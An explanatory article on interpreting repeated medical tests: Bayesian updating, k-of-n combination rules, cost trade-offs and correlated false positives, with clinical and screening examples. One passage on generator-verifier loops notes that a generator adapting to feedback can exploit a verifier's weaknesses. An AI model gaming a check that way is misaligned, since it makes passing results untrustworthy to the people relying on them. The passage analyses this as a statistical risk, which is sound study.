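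Balayla later presents the threshold as a guide to decisions. *Information Threshold, Bayesian Inference and Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that someone has enough evidence once the probabilities before and after seeing it add up to 1, because more evidence would not improve the conclusion much. Balayla's example is judging whether a stranger in the street is married. An observer sees the stranger holding someone's hand, then a child between them, then rings on both, and finally learns that they share an address. The observer will be satisfied at some point, but a curious neighbour can stop much earlier than an insurer who must decide whether to pay a widow's pension.

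McGill University's *Prevalence threshold*, a profile of Balayla, quotes a similar claim, that the threshold is a "tipping point" beyond which further information brings diminishing returns. The main example contradicts this. After two positives, the probability of having the condition is 76.6%, already far above the prevalence threshold of 19.1%. A third positive raises it to 98.3%, which is enough for a doctor with an action threshold of 95.2% to act. The flat part of Balayla's curve shows only that a higher base rate adds little to the predictive value of one positive result.

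Using the prevalence threshold to decide when to act would also make the standard of proof depend on the test. The predictive value at the threshold is 80.9% for the test in the main example, 90.7% for the coronavirus test and 69.1% for a poor test with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 85%. A surgeon who followed this standard could operate with less certainty after using a worse test, even though the operation would be just as dangerous.

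A rule that leaves out costs still implies a cost ratio. Acting at the predictive value that corresponds to the prevalence threshold treats a false alarm as √(likelihood ratio) times as bad as a missed case, whatever the disease or treatment. That is 4.2 times as bad for the test in the main example and 9.7 times for the coronavirus test. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* makes a similar criticism of an older measure, the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). Using that index to choose a test's cut-off also assumes a cost ratio, which changes with the prevalence. According to the note, that ratio is unlikely to reflect what decision-makers want.

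These objections matter for repeated testing because *On the formalism of the screening paradox* (Balayla, 2021) uses the predictive value at the threshold as the target in the counting formula. The "paradox" is that successful screening and treatment make a disease rarer, which lowers the predictive value of later positives. In a simulated epidemic, using a test as accurate as the coronavirus test, Balayla requires three positives when 0.01% of people are infected, two at 2% and one at the peak of 52%. These numbers follow correctly from the target, but the target would be the same whether the treatment was a week's rest or an amputation. In the main example, Balayla's target always requires three positives, while the formula with costs can require anything from none to four or more.

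The threshold has some value as a warning about false positives. Contemporary OB/GYN reported a review by Balayla and colleagues that compared the thresholds of ten screening tests with how common the conditions were. The threshold was 7% and the prevalence 0.2% for noninvasive prenatal testing, compared with 21% and 0.2% for Pap testing. Balayla advised doctors to tell patients whose risk is below the threshold that a positive may be unreliable until a diagnostic test confirms it. This advice is sensible, but patients would learn more from the predictive value. The reported thresholds imply that roughly 26% of positives would be correct for the prenatal test and 3% for the Pap test, a large difference that is lost when both risks are described only as "below the threshold".

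### When one result is negative

The counting formula assumes an unbroken run of positives, but a real series may include a negative. In the main example, a negative result divides the odds by 9.5. This cancels ln 9.5 / ln 18, or about 0.78, of a positive. With m negatives in the series, the number of positives required is

n = [ln(target odds / odds before) + m × ln(1 / likelihood ratio of a negative)] / ln(likelihood ratio of a positive), rounded up

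With a base rate of 1%, reaching the 95% target takes three positives with no negatives, four with one negative, or five with two. The order makes no difference if the results are conditionally independent.

Balayla gives negatives more weight than this. *Derivation of Generalized Equations for the Predictive Value of Sequential Screening Tests* (2020) treats a negative that interrupts the positives as "dominant" when the condition is rare, and concludes that the person is unlikely to have the condition. The 2022 paper similarly says that a person who gets a negative before reaching the target is more likely to be free of the disease.

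That is true early in the series. Even after two positives, a negative lowers the probability to 25.6%. But a doctor with a 99% target needs four positives in the main example, and if a negative comes after three, the probability is still 86.1%. The error comes from comparing the reliability of a single positive and a single negative at the original base rate, which ignores the three earlier positives. Balayla's own formula for interrupted runs correctly accounts for them and gives a 13.9% chance that the condition is absent.

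The 2020 paper also covers series of different tests, where each result multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio. After one positive in the main example, a positive result on a second test would be enough to reach 95% if that test had a ratio of at least 105. A test with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.1% has a ratio just above 105.

Negative results lower the probability, so readers need to know the total number of tests to interpret the number of positives. If a laboratory reports three positives but leaves out two negatives, the probability will seem to be 98.3%, but with all five results it is 39.5%.

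Scientific research has the same problem when journals publish mainly positive findings. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) apply this kind of calculation to replication in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*. A study's statistical power, the probability that it detects a real effect, corresponds to sensitivity, and its significance level to 1 − specificity. With 80% power and a 5% significance level, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 16, close to the 18 in the main example.

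Moonesinghe and colleagues calculate how many of ten studies must be significant to make a finding at least 70% likely to be true. If the odds that it is true are 1 to 10 before the studies, three must be significant. At 1 to 100 the number is five, and at 1 to 10,000 it is eight. They assume that the studies are weak, with only 20% power, and that all ten results are available, so the calculation does not allow for selective reporting. They warn that even modest bias can sharply reduce the probability that the finding is true. The paper also cites a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

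The counting formula also leaves out people who have the condition but don't test positive enough times in a row. It gives the probability that someone has the condition after three positives in a row. But at a sensitivity of 90%, about 27 of every 100 people with the condition would have at least one negative in three tests.

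## Requiring all, any or some of the tests to be positive

A clinic that requires three positives in a row misses anyone with the condition who has even one negative. It could miss fewer cases by running a set number of tests and allowing one or two negatives.

A k-of-n rule counts a case as positive when at least k of n tests are positive. The all-of-n rule (k = n) requires every test to be positive, while the any-of-n rule (k = 1) requires only one. Medical writers also call these rules "believe the negative" and "believe the positive", after the result they accept when the tests disagree. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, list several more names and give examples of both rules from the coronavirus pandemic. To estimate how many people had been infected, a study in Vienna required all three tests to be positive,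 while one in Santiago, Chile, required at least one of four.

### Error rates of each rule

If the tests are equally accurate and conditionally independent, the all rule multiplies the chances of a positive:

sensitivity of all-of-n = sensitivityⁿ

false-positive rate of all-of-n = (1 − specificity)ⁿ

The any rule fails to flag someone only if every test is negative, so it multiplies the chances of a negative:

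sensitivity of any-of-n = 1 − (1 − sensitivity)ⁿ

false-positive rate of any-of-n = 1 − specificityⁿ

For values of k in between, several patterns of results can satisfy the rule, and the binomial formula adds them up. If q is the probability that one test is positive, then

P(at least k positives) = sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) = n! / (j! × (n − j)!) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n tests are positive. Putting the sensitivity in place of q gives the sensitivity of the rule, and putting 1 − specificity in place of q gives its false-positive rate.

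With the test from the main example, a person with the condition gets exactly two positives out of three with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3% and three with probability 72.9%, so they meet the 2-of-3 rule with probability 97.2%. A person without the condition meets it with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%. The last three columns below show the results of applying each rule to the same 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the condition.

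| Rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Missed cases | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90.0% | 5% | 10.0 | 495 | 15.4% |
| Any of 3 | 99.9% | 14.3% | 0.1 | 1,412 | 6.6% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.725% | 2.8 | 71.8 | 57.5% |
| All of 3 | 72.9% | 0.0125% | 27.1 | 1.2 | 98.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.116% | 0.9 | 11.5 | 89.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% | 8.1 | 0.3 | 99.7% |

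Requiring all three tests to be positive gives a predictive value of 98.3% but finds only 72.9% of cases. Each additional test that must be positive removes 95% of the remaining false positives but also loses 10% of the remaining cases. Requiring only one positive result out of three misses almost no cases, but 14 in every 100 healthy people get at least one false positive.

The same trade-off occurs with real tests. *Evaluation of the performance of rapid diagnostic tests in point-of-care conditions* calculates how pairs of rapid tests for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, would have performed among pregnant women in Colombia. When one positive result was enough, the pairs had sensitivities of 92.4% to 98.7% and specificities of 97.5% to 99.6%. When both tests had to be positive, sensitivity was 86.1% to 96.2% and specificity was at least 99.7%.

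A majority rule, such as 2-of-3 or 3-of-5, can reduce both false positives and missed cases. In *Replicate Testing of Clinical Endpoints Can Prevent No-Go Decisions for Beneficial Vaccines*, Rosenbloom, Dudášová and colleagues (2023) show that with an odd number of independent tests, both error rates keep falling as the number of tests grows, provided each is below 50% for a single test. If a single test's error rate x is small, their approximation for three tests is 3x². For the main example, this gives 0.75% false positives and 3% missed cases, close to the exact 0.725% and 2.8%.

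Taking the majority verdict of several human readers also seems to improve accuracy, though less consistently. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* simulated 250 groups of each size from three to nine people reading X-rays of the lower spine. Every group's majority beat its average member on sensitivity and specificity combined, but sensitivity alone clearly improved only in groups of seven or nine.

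### Why four out of five beats three out of three

In the table, the 4-of-5 rule has about a quarter of the false-positive rate of the all-of-3 rule and less than a third as many missed cases, although it looks looser because it allows one negative result.

A healthy person needs three errors to test positive under all-of-3 and at least four under 4-of-5. The fourth error makes any particular pattern of errors 20 times less likely. The one correct result can be any of the five, which offsets part of that reduction, but the probability still falls from 0.05³, or 0.0125%, to about 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95, or 0.003%. Among people with the condition, all-of-3 misses the 27.1% who have at least one error in three tests, while 4-of-5 misses the 8.1% who have at least two errors in five.

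This takes two more tests per person, or 50,000 tests for the 10,000 people instead of 30,000. Stopping as soon as the outcome is certain reduces these totals to about 21,300 and 10,700 without changing any decision. The all rule still needs only half as many tests, because most people are healthy and one negative result is enough to decide the outcome.

Rosenbloom and colleagues suggest a compromise that uses fewer tests, in which only people whose first test is positive take the others. If a clinic applied this to 4-of-5, the 585 people with a positive first result would each take four more tests, and at least three of those would have to be positive. The clinic would use 12,340 tests, find 85.3% of cases and flag 0.0024% of healthy people. It would still miss fewer cases and flag fewer healthy people than with all-of-3 and early stopping, though it would use about 15% more tests. But the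 rule's sensitivity can't exceed the first test's, so a clinic that cannot accept missing 10% of cases needs a more sensitive first test or a different rule.

Rosenbloom and colleagues designed the method for vaccine trials, where false positives make a vaccine look less effective than it is. Suppose 2,000 people receive a perfect vaccine, 2,000 receive a placebo, and 2% of the placebo group become infected. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would find about 60 cases in the placebo group and 20 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine would appear only 67% effective. Requiring two positive results out of three tests would lower the false-positive rate to about 0.03% and raise the estimated effectiveness to about 98.5%, if the test missed no infections.

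False positives are a bigger problem when a trial tests people often, since each round is another chance of one. In a simulated trial of a vaccine with a true efficacy of 85%, the estimate from single tests never exceeded 74%, however often participants gave samples. Retesting the positives under a 2-of-3 rule cut the false-positive rate a thousandfold. These gains depend on errors being independent, but an antibody that causes a false positive once will probably cause another on a retest.

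### Choosing n and k

Statisticians have studied this choice since at least the 1960s. Fanshawe and colleagues trace k-of-n screening to a 1964 paper by Nissen-Meyer. In 1978 Cornell examined how long a series of repeated screening tests should be. In 1988 Lachenbruch studied procedures with several readings, including how to order tests to minimize cost while keeping misdiagnoses within set limits. Lau's *On repeated screening tests* (1989) returned to Nissen-Meyer's problem. It looks for values of n and k that meet a given standard, such as a limit on each error rate, assuming that the accuracy of a single test is known and that results are conditionally independent. A 1991 sequel allowed for dependent results.

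Anyone with a computer can now find the answer by trying the possibilities in order. Suppose a clinic wants to find at least 95% of cases and to flag at most 0.1% of people without the condition. For each number of tests n, starting from 1, the clinic finds the smallest number of positives k that meets the false-positive limit. A larger k would miss more, so if this k finds fewer than 95% of cases, no k works for that n, and the clinic tries the next n.

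| Tests (n) | Smallest k within the limit | False-positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | none | – | – |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0125% | 72.9% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.048% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.009% | 98.4% |

The answer is 4-of-6, but two rules with fewer tests come close. 3-of-4 falls short on sensitivity by 0.2 percentage points, and 3-of-5 exceeds the false-positive limit by 0.016 points. A clinic that chose 95% sensitivity because it is a round number should probably settle for 3-of-4, which uses two fewer tests per person.

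Limits on error rates ignore the base rate, as significance levels do. The alternative is to minimise the expected cost of mistakes per person:

expected cost = base rate × (1 − sensitivity of the rule) × M + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate of the rule × F

In the main example, with three tests, requiring at least two positives instead of all three finds 24.3 more cases and causes 70.5 more false alarms. This is worthwhile if the harm of a missed case, M, is more than 2.9 times the harm of a false alarm, F.

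This formula alone does not determine n. If errors are independent and tests are free, another test never makes the best available rule worse, so the formula gives no reason to stop adding tests. The clinic has to include a price per test or decide how many tests it can afford.

For a given n, there is a shortcut to the best k. The clinic should act on a count of positives only if that count raises the probability of the condition above the action threshold. With k positives, the other n − k results are negative, so the earlier formula for mixed results gives

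k = [ln((1 − base rate) / base rate) + ln(F / M) + n × ln(1 / LR−)] / [ln(LR+) + ln(1 / LR−)], rounded up

where LR+ and LR− are the likelihood ratios of a positive and a negative result. An answer of zero or less means that the clinic should act whatever the tests show, and one above n means that no result would justify acting.

The predictive value of a whole rule can mislead when choosing k, because it is an average over everyone who meets the rule. With a base rate of 1%, 3-of-5 has a predictive value of 89.6%, but people with exactly three positives have only a 39.5% chance of having the condition. A clinic that considers missed cases and false alarms equally bad, and so has a threshold of 50%, should leave these people untreated by using 4-of-5. Compared with 3-of-5, this misses 7.3 more cases but avoids 11.2 false alarms.

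### How the best k changes

For five tests as accurate as the one in the main example, the shortcut gives these values of k:

| Base rate | Missed case 20 times as bad | Both equally bad | False alarm 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 4 | 5 |

As with an unbroken run of positives, the number required, k, rises only slowly as the condition becomes rarer or a false alarm becomes worse. A tenfold fall in the base rate or a tenfold rise in the relative harm of a false alarm adds less than 0.5 to k before rounding. Each extra test adds about 0.44, whatever the base rate and relative harm. In a very long series, the best rule for this test therefore requires a little under half of the results to be positive. In a short series, the base rate and relative harm can make the best rule "any" or "all".

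With two tests, the only choices are to require both to be positive or to accept either. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, modelled a rapid coronavirus test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%, combined with a laboratory test at 90% and 98%. Among 100,000 people, 20% of them infected, requiring both positives missed 7,400 infections and gave 48 false positives. Accepting either positive missed 600 infections and gave 3,952 false positives. In this example, accepting either is better unless a false positive is at least 1.7 times as bad as a missed infection.

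Pokharel and colleagues also considered a prevalence of 0.05%, as might occur in border screening, which means 50 of the 100,000 people are infected. By the same arithmetic, accepting either positive finds about 17 more infections than requiring both, but causes almost 4,900 more false alarms. Accepting either is worthwhile only if a missed infection is at least 287 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be true of a dangerous new virus at a border, so a low base rate alone doesn't determine which rule to use.

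### When the tests differ

Counting positives treats all tests as equally informative. That is right for repeats of one test, but it can waste information when the tests differ. Two tests can give four patterns of results, and a rule classifies each pattern as positive or negative, so there are 16 possible rules. Three tests allow 256 rules and four allow 65,536, most of which are not k-of-n rules.

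In a 2024 preprint of their paper, Böttcher and colleagues describe an algorithm that calculates the sensitivity and false-positive rate of every rule and keeps the most efficient ones. The user can then pick a rule with a suitable balance between the two errors. For three coronavirus antigen tests, made by Abbott, Innova and Siemens, the algorithm kept four rules besides the trivial ones that call everybody positive or everybody negative:

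| Rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens positive | 68.7% | 0% |
| Siemens positive, or both of the others | 84.6% | 0.003% |
| Siemens or Abbott positive | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Any of the three positive | 97.5% | 1.3% |

The 2-of-3 rule is not on the list. It would have a sensitivity of 79.1% and the same 0.003% false-positive rate as the second rule, which finds more cases because a positive Siemens result is enough on its own. That makes sense if the Siemens test never gives a false positive, as its median specificity of 100% implies. But the 95% confidence interval extends down to 98%, where the second rule would flag 2% of uninfected people and the simpler 2-of-3 rule only about 0.03%. A search like this finds the best rule for the estimates it uses, so a rule may rank first because one of those estimates is too optimistic.

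### How often to repeat a bowel-cancer test

In bowel-cancer screening, people may take a test for hidden blood in the stool on several days, since a tumour may not bleed every day. One positive test makes the overall result positive, so this is an any-of-n rule. Sangnawakij and Böhning (2023), in *On repeated diagnostic testing in screening for a medical condition*, asked how many repetitions such screening needs to reach a chosen overall sensitivity.

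If every cancer had the same chance s of causing a positive on a given day, the answer would be simple:

n = ln(1 − target sensitivity) / ln(1 − s), rounded up

If the daily sensitivity, s, is 30%, for instance, detecting 90% of cancers would take seven tests. But the data, from St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, covered only people who had tested positive at least once. Leaving out the unknown number of people with cancer who never tested positive makes the test seem more sensitive than it is. With s at 30% and six tests, about 12% of people with cancer would never test positive, and estimating daily sensitivity from the rest would give 34%.

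Sangnawakij and Böhning therefore used a zero-truncated binomial model. It divides the ordinary binomial probability of x positives by the probability of getting at least one:

P(x positives, given at least one) = C(n, x) × sˣ × (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ˣ / [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ]

Fitting this to the people who tested positive gives an estimate of s, and from that an estimate of the share with no positives. The model also lets s differ between groups of people, without defining the groups in advance. If half of all cancers had a daily chance of 50% and the other half 10%, the average would still be 30%, but detecting 90% of them would take 16 tests instead of seven. The easily detected cancers show up in the first few days, and the later tests mostly serve to find those that rarely bleed.

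For the Sydney data, they concluded that reaching an overall sensitivity of 90% would require two weeks of testing instead of the one week then in use. In simulations, the estimates became more accurate with more repetitions and more people. The method still relies on the model to infer unobserved cases, so a group of cancers that almost never bleed would be hard to detect in the data.

The two-week answer is also based only on sensitivity. If two weeks meant 14 tests, each with the 95% specificity of the main example, 51% of healthy people would get at least one false positive, compared with 30% after seven tests. A programme that refers everyone with a positive result for colonoscopy would need to weigh those false positives before doubling the number of tests, or consider requiring more than one positive.

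### Retrying until a test passes

People often apply an any-of-n rule without meaning to. Suppose a factory inspects parts with a test that detects 90% of faults, and reinspects any part that fails until it passes. A faulty part has a 10% chance of passing the first inspection, but its chance of passing at least once is 27% in three attempts, 65% in ten and 88% in twenty. Because only a pass ends the process, each reinspection gives a faulty part another chance to be accepted, though the inspectors may believe they are being careful by checking again.

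The mistake is to ignore the failures that came before the final pass. With the accuracy of the main example, a failure followed by a pass raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 1.9%. The factory therefore ships a part that is almost twice as likely to be faulty as an uninspected one. Reinspection is legitimate if the factory chooses n and k beforehand and counts every result.

A current version of the problem arises in generator-verifier loops, where one program proposes solutions, such as pieces of computer code, until one scores well enough on an automatic check that takes little compute. Each attempt tests a new proposal instead of repeating the same case, but the chance of a false acceptance still grows with each attempt. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) studies when such a loop can safely stop.

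Suppose 1% of proposals are correct and the verifier passes 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the others. The chance that the loop has stopped on a wrong proposal is 5% after one round, 38% after ten and 80% after fifty. Of the proposals that pass, 84.6% are wrong, the same share as in the main example. That share stays constant only if the proposals do not change in response to the verifier. Hegazy and colleagues point out that a generator adapting to feedback can find proposals that exploit the verifier's weaknesses, so a verifier that is reliable on isolated checks may become much less reliable when it is reused.

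One method requires stronger evidence when there are more chances to be wrong. It uses past runs with known answers to calculate an "e-value" for each proposal, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 for wrong proposals. A wrong proposal therefore has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of reaching an e-value of 200. If the user allows a 10% risk of a false acceptance and divides it equally among 20 rounds, each round gets 0.5%, so a proposal needs an e-value of 200 to be accepted on its own.

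When the verifier's accuracy is known, the best e-value is the likelihood ratio. In the example, one pass has an e-value of only 18, which would not be enough to accept a proposal. Two independent passes for the same proposal would have a combined e-value of 18 × 18 = 324. Requiring both would keep the chance of accepting a wrong proposal in 20 rounds to about 4.5%, well within the limit.

Even so, about 23% of the accepted proposals would be wrong. The 10% limit applies to all runs, and the many runs that accept nothing count as error-free. Someone who receives an accepted proposal needs to know its predictive value, which still depends on how often the generator is right.

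## Repeated tests that make the same mistake

In the main example, three positives in a row raise the probability of the condition from 1% to 98.3%. That figure assumes conditional independence, which means that a false positive on one test doesn't make a healthy person more likely to get another. This holds for some errors, such as a technician misreading a result. But a healthy person may also carry an antibody that triggers the test, and it will probably trigger the next one too. Repeating the test therefore removes random errors but not persistent ones.

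A test's specificity does not show how many of its false positives are random and how many are persistent. If a study tests each healthy person once and 5% test positive, the errors could be all random, all persistent or some of each.

### People who always test positive

Suppose 1% of healthy people always test positive, and the rest test positive at random 4.04% of the time. The overall false-positive rate is still 5% (1% + 99% × 4.04%). Of the 9,900 healthy people in the main example, 99 always test positive. People with the condition still test positive at random 90% of the time.

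| Positives in a row | Condition present | Healthy, always positive | Healthy, positive by chance | Predictive value | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 99 | 396 | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 2 | 81 | 99 | 16 | 41.3% | 76.6% |
| 3 | 72.9 | 99 | 0.6 | 42.2% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 65.6 | 99 | 0.03 | 39.9% | 99.9% |

The second positive is still useful because it eliminates all but 16 of the 396 random false positives. With so few left, the third positive raises the predictive value by only about one percentage point. The fourth lowers it, because each further test excludes 10% of the remaining people with the condition and none of the 99 who always test positive. After ten positives, the predictive value would be only 26%.

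In this model, a fourth positive is therefore weak evidence against the condition. A negative after three positives is strong evidence for it, raising the probability from 42.2% to 92.2%, because it rules out the person being one of the 99. With real tests, someone with a lasting cause of false positives will probably test negative now and then, which would make a negative result less informative.

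The fall also depends on the test missing cases at random. If the same 90 people with the condition tested positive every time, the predictive value would rise towards 90/189, or 47.6%, and stay there.

The ceiling is harder to escape. If a share r of healthy people always test positive and the others do so with probability f, then

likelihood ratio of n positives = sensitivityⁿ / [r + (1 − r) × fⁿ]

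The denominator never falls below r, however large n is, so the ratio never exceeds 1/r. If r is 1%, the ratio cannot exceed 100, so starting odds of 1 to 99 cannot rise above 100 to 99, a probability of 50.3%.

When the condition is rare, even a very small group of healthy people who always test positive matters. If this group made up 0.1% of healthy people (r = 0.1%), someone with three positives would have an 86.8% probability of having the condition. For three positives to give a 95% probability, r would have to be below about 0.026%, or fewer than three of the 9,900 healthy people. Showing with 95% confidence that r is below that limit would require repeatedly testing about 11,500 healthy people and finding no persistent false positives.

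### Conditional correlation

Persistent errors are one cause of conditional dependence between test results. Pokharel and colleagues explain that when this dependence is positive, a second test is more sensitive in people who tested positive the first time than in those who tested negative. False positives can recur in the same way. The correlation between the two results, calculated separately for people with and without the condition, measures the strength of the dependence. It is 0 if the results are conditionally independent and 1 if they always agree.

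With Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the formulas for two tests are

P(both positive | condition present) = Se₁ × Se₂ + ρ₊ × √[Se₁(1 − Se₁) × Se₂(1 − Se₂)]

P(both positive | condition absent) = (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) + ρ₋ × √[Sp₁(1 − Sp₁) × Sp₂(1 − Sp₂)]

Here ρ₊ is the correlation among people with the condition and ρ₋ is the correlation among people without it. In each formula, the first product is the proportion of double positives that independence predicts. The other term, the conditional covariance, is the excess over that prediction. According to Fanshawe and colleagues, Vacek introduced the version with covariances in *The effect of conditional dependence on the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1985), and statisticians have used it often since.

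When the same test is repeated, the square roots simplify to Se(1 − Se) and Sp(1 − Sp). In the main example, the chance that a healthy person tests positive twice is therefore 0.25% + ρ₋ × 4.75%. Because 4.75% is 19 times 0.25%, even a weak correlation has a large effect. In the model with 99 persistent false positives, ρ₋ is 0.19 and 1.16% of healthy people test positive twice, almost five times as many as if the errors were independent.

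The next table shows the predictive value of two positives in the main example when the correlation is the same in both groups.

| Correlation | Condition present, both positive | Condition absent, both positive | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0 | 24.8 | 76.6% |
| 0.1 | 81.9 | 71.8 | 53.3% |
| 0.25 | 83.3 | 142.3 | 36.9% |
| 0.5 | 85.5 | 259.9 | 24.8% |
| 1 | 90.0 | 495.0 | 15.4% |

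With a correlation of 1, the second result always matches the first, so it adds no information. A negative correlation among healthy people would make double false positives rarer, but here it could not go below about −0.05, because the probability of a double false positive cannot be negative. For a clinic that requires two positives, dependence among healthy people can therefore increase double false positives much more than it can reduce them.

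When two tests tend to err on the same people, the effect depends on the rule for combining their results. If both tests must be positive, this tendency adds false alarms among healthy people and reduces missed cases among people with the condition, compared with independent tests. If one positive is enough, it reduces false alarms and adds missed cases. *Conditional dependence between tests affects the diagnosis and surveillance of animal diseases* (Gardner, Stryhn and colleagues, 2000) uses published data on toxoplasmosis and brucellosis in pigs and Johne's disease in cattle to show how large the dependence between blood tests is likely to be. For thyroid hormone tests, Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues found that the sensitivity of a pair depended critically on the correlation between the two tests.

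Fanshawe and colleagues also mention two investigations of repeated or serial testing. In *Reliability, decision rules, and the value of repeated tests* (1982), Politser explored numerically how the correlations change the performance of the any and all rules. In *Correlation between serial tests made disease probability estimates erroneous* (2009), van Walraven and colleagues simulated what happens when the first result determines who takes the second test. Accuracy estimates that ignore this selection are generally biased, by an amount that depends partly on the prevalence and the conditional dependence.

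A hidden difference between people is enough to produce the correlation. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) derives the covariance for people who fall into two unrecognised groups. For a repeated test, if a share w of healthy people have a false-positive rate a and the rest have a rate b, it is

covariance = w × (1 − w) × (a − b)²

With w at 1%, a at 100% and b at 4.04%, the covariance is 0.91%, which is the excess of double false positives in the model above. If half of healthy people had a false-positive rate of 7% and the other half 3%, the covariance would be only 0.04%. Two positives would then have a predictive value of 73.8%, slightly below the 76.6% under independence. In the paper's simulations, ignoring hidden groups generally caused little bias, even when the groups had a moderate effect on accuracy. A small group with a very high error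 rate is therefore a problem, even though moderate variation between people may be harmless.

### Repeated stool tests in Oxford

Fanshawe and colleagues measured the dependence in data from Oxford. Between March 2017 and March 2020, a hospital laboratory used the faecal immunochemical test to look for traces of blood in stool samples from adults with symptoms. Hospital records showed who had bowel cancer. Of the 1,309 people with two test results, 10 had cancer.

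| First result | Second result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 8 | 63 |
| Positive | Negative | 1 | 66 |
| Negative | Positive | 0 | 48 |
| Negative | Negative | 1 | 1,122 |

The first test was positive for 129 of the 1,299 people without cancer, or 9.9%. If the second test had had the same false positive rate and its errors had been independent of the first test's, about 13 of those 129 people would have tested positive again. Almost half did (63). Among people without cancer whose first test was negative, only 4% tested positive on the second.

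After one positive, the chance of cancer was 9 in 138, or 6.5%. A second, independent positive would have raised it to about 39%, but only 8 of the 71 people with two positives, or 11%, had cancer. The first positive had a likelihood ratio of 9.1. Among people who had already tested positive, a second positive had a ratio of only (8/9)/(63/129), or 1.8.

The data include only ten cancers, so the estimated correlation of 0.67 among people with cancer is very uncertain. It would be hard to estimate without the one cancer that both tests missed. When Fanshawe and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for cancers missing from the records, the 95% range for this correlation was 0.07 to 0.93. Among people without cancer, the correlation was 0.48, with a range of 0.40 to 0.56, so the evidence that false positives recur is much stronger. The 11% is also uncertain, with a range of roughly 6% to 21%,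 but even the upper end is far below 39%. The data are also limited to people who took the test twice, who may differ from other patients.

Dependence between the tests also changes what a clinic gains by referring everyone with at least one positive result. If the two tests were independent, this rule would have a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 81.1%. The observed figures were 90.0% and 86.4%. The second test found no additional cancers and added 48 false positives, about 37 for every 1,000 people without cancer.

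Two results per person limit how often a third could be positive. Suppose that each person without cancer has a constant personal chance of testing positive. The probability of n positives in a row is then the average of the nth powers of those chances. The Oxford data give estimates of the averages for the first and second powers, which limit the average for the third. Of the 63 people with two false positives, between 33 and 60 would test positive a third time. If errors were independent, about one person would have three false positives. Even if the test detected all eight cancers again, between 12% and 20% of the people with three positives would have cancer, compared with 85% if errors were independent.

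Lau's *On dependent repeated screening tests* (1991) uses canonical moments, a rescaled form of such averages, to choose n and k for a k-of-n rule when results are dependent.

### A proposal for four stool tests

*Potential Impact of Updated Bayesian Deduction in Medicine* (Collet, Quezada-Diaz and Taramasco, 2025) proposes giving people four of these stool tests within a short time to decide who needs a colonoscopy urgently. The proposal is aimed at Chile, where patients with symptoms can wait more than a year for a colonoscopy in a public hospital. After each result, Bayes' theorem gives a new probability of cancer, which becomes the base rate for the next test, while the error rates stay the same. This is equivalent to the counting formula and, as the paper states, also requires the tests to be independent.

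For the region around Santiago, Collet and colleagues assume a sensitivity of 73%, a specificity of 94% and a cancer prevalence of 19.6 in 100,000. With these figures, the probability of cancer is 0.24% after one positive result, 2.8% after two and over 81% after four. Of 100,000 people, about seven would test positive four times, and 1.3 of those would be healthy.

They argue that repeated tests are independent because tumours bleed intermittently and people sometimes handle samples badly. Intermittent bleeding could explain why someone with cancer tests positive one day and negative the next, but it doesn't make false positives independent. Haemorrhoids, which the paper mentions as a cause of false positives, can keep bleeding for weeks. If one healthy person in 1,000 had a source of bleeding that always triggered the test, about 100 more healthy people would get four positives, and the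 chance of cancer after four positives would be about 5% instead of 81%.

The Oxford data suggest that false positives often recur, at least among people with symptoms. If half of the false positives around Santiago recurred on the second test, as they did in Oxford, the chance of cancer after two positives would be about 0.35%, an eighth of the 2.8% that Collet and colleagues calculate.

Ranking patients by their number of positives may still be sensible when colonoscopies are scarce. In Oxford, 1 of 1,123 people with no positives had cancer, compared with 1 of 115 with one positive and 8 of 71 with two. But a clinic that compared the calculated probabilities with an action threshold could refer many people whose real risk was well below it.

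### Changing the test, the sample or the timing

The best remedy depends on the cause of the error. The table shows which kinds of repeat are likely to expose a false positive.

| Cause of the false positive | Same sample again | New sample at once | New sample later | Different kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random misreading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mislabelled or contaminated sample | No | Yes | Yes | Only on a new sample |
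| Temporary state, such as a recent illness | No | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Lasting trait, such as an antibody | No | No | No | Possibly |

*Reconciling Binary Replicates* (2025) calls the distinction between technical and biological replicates essential for avoiding misinterpretation in medical studies. A technical replicate repeats the measurement on the same sample, while a biological replicate uses a new one. Ten matching results from one tube of blood are good evidence that the machine is consistent, but not that the tube contains the right person's blood.

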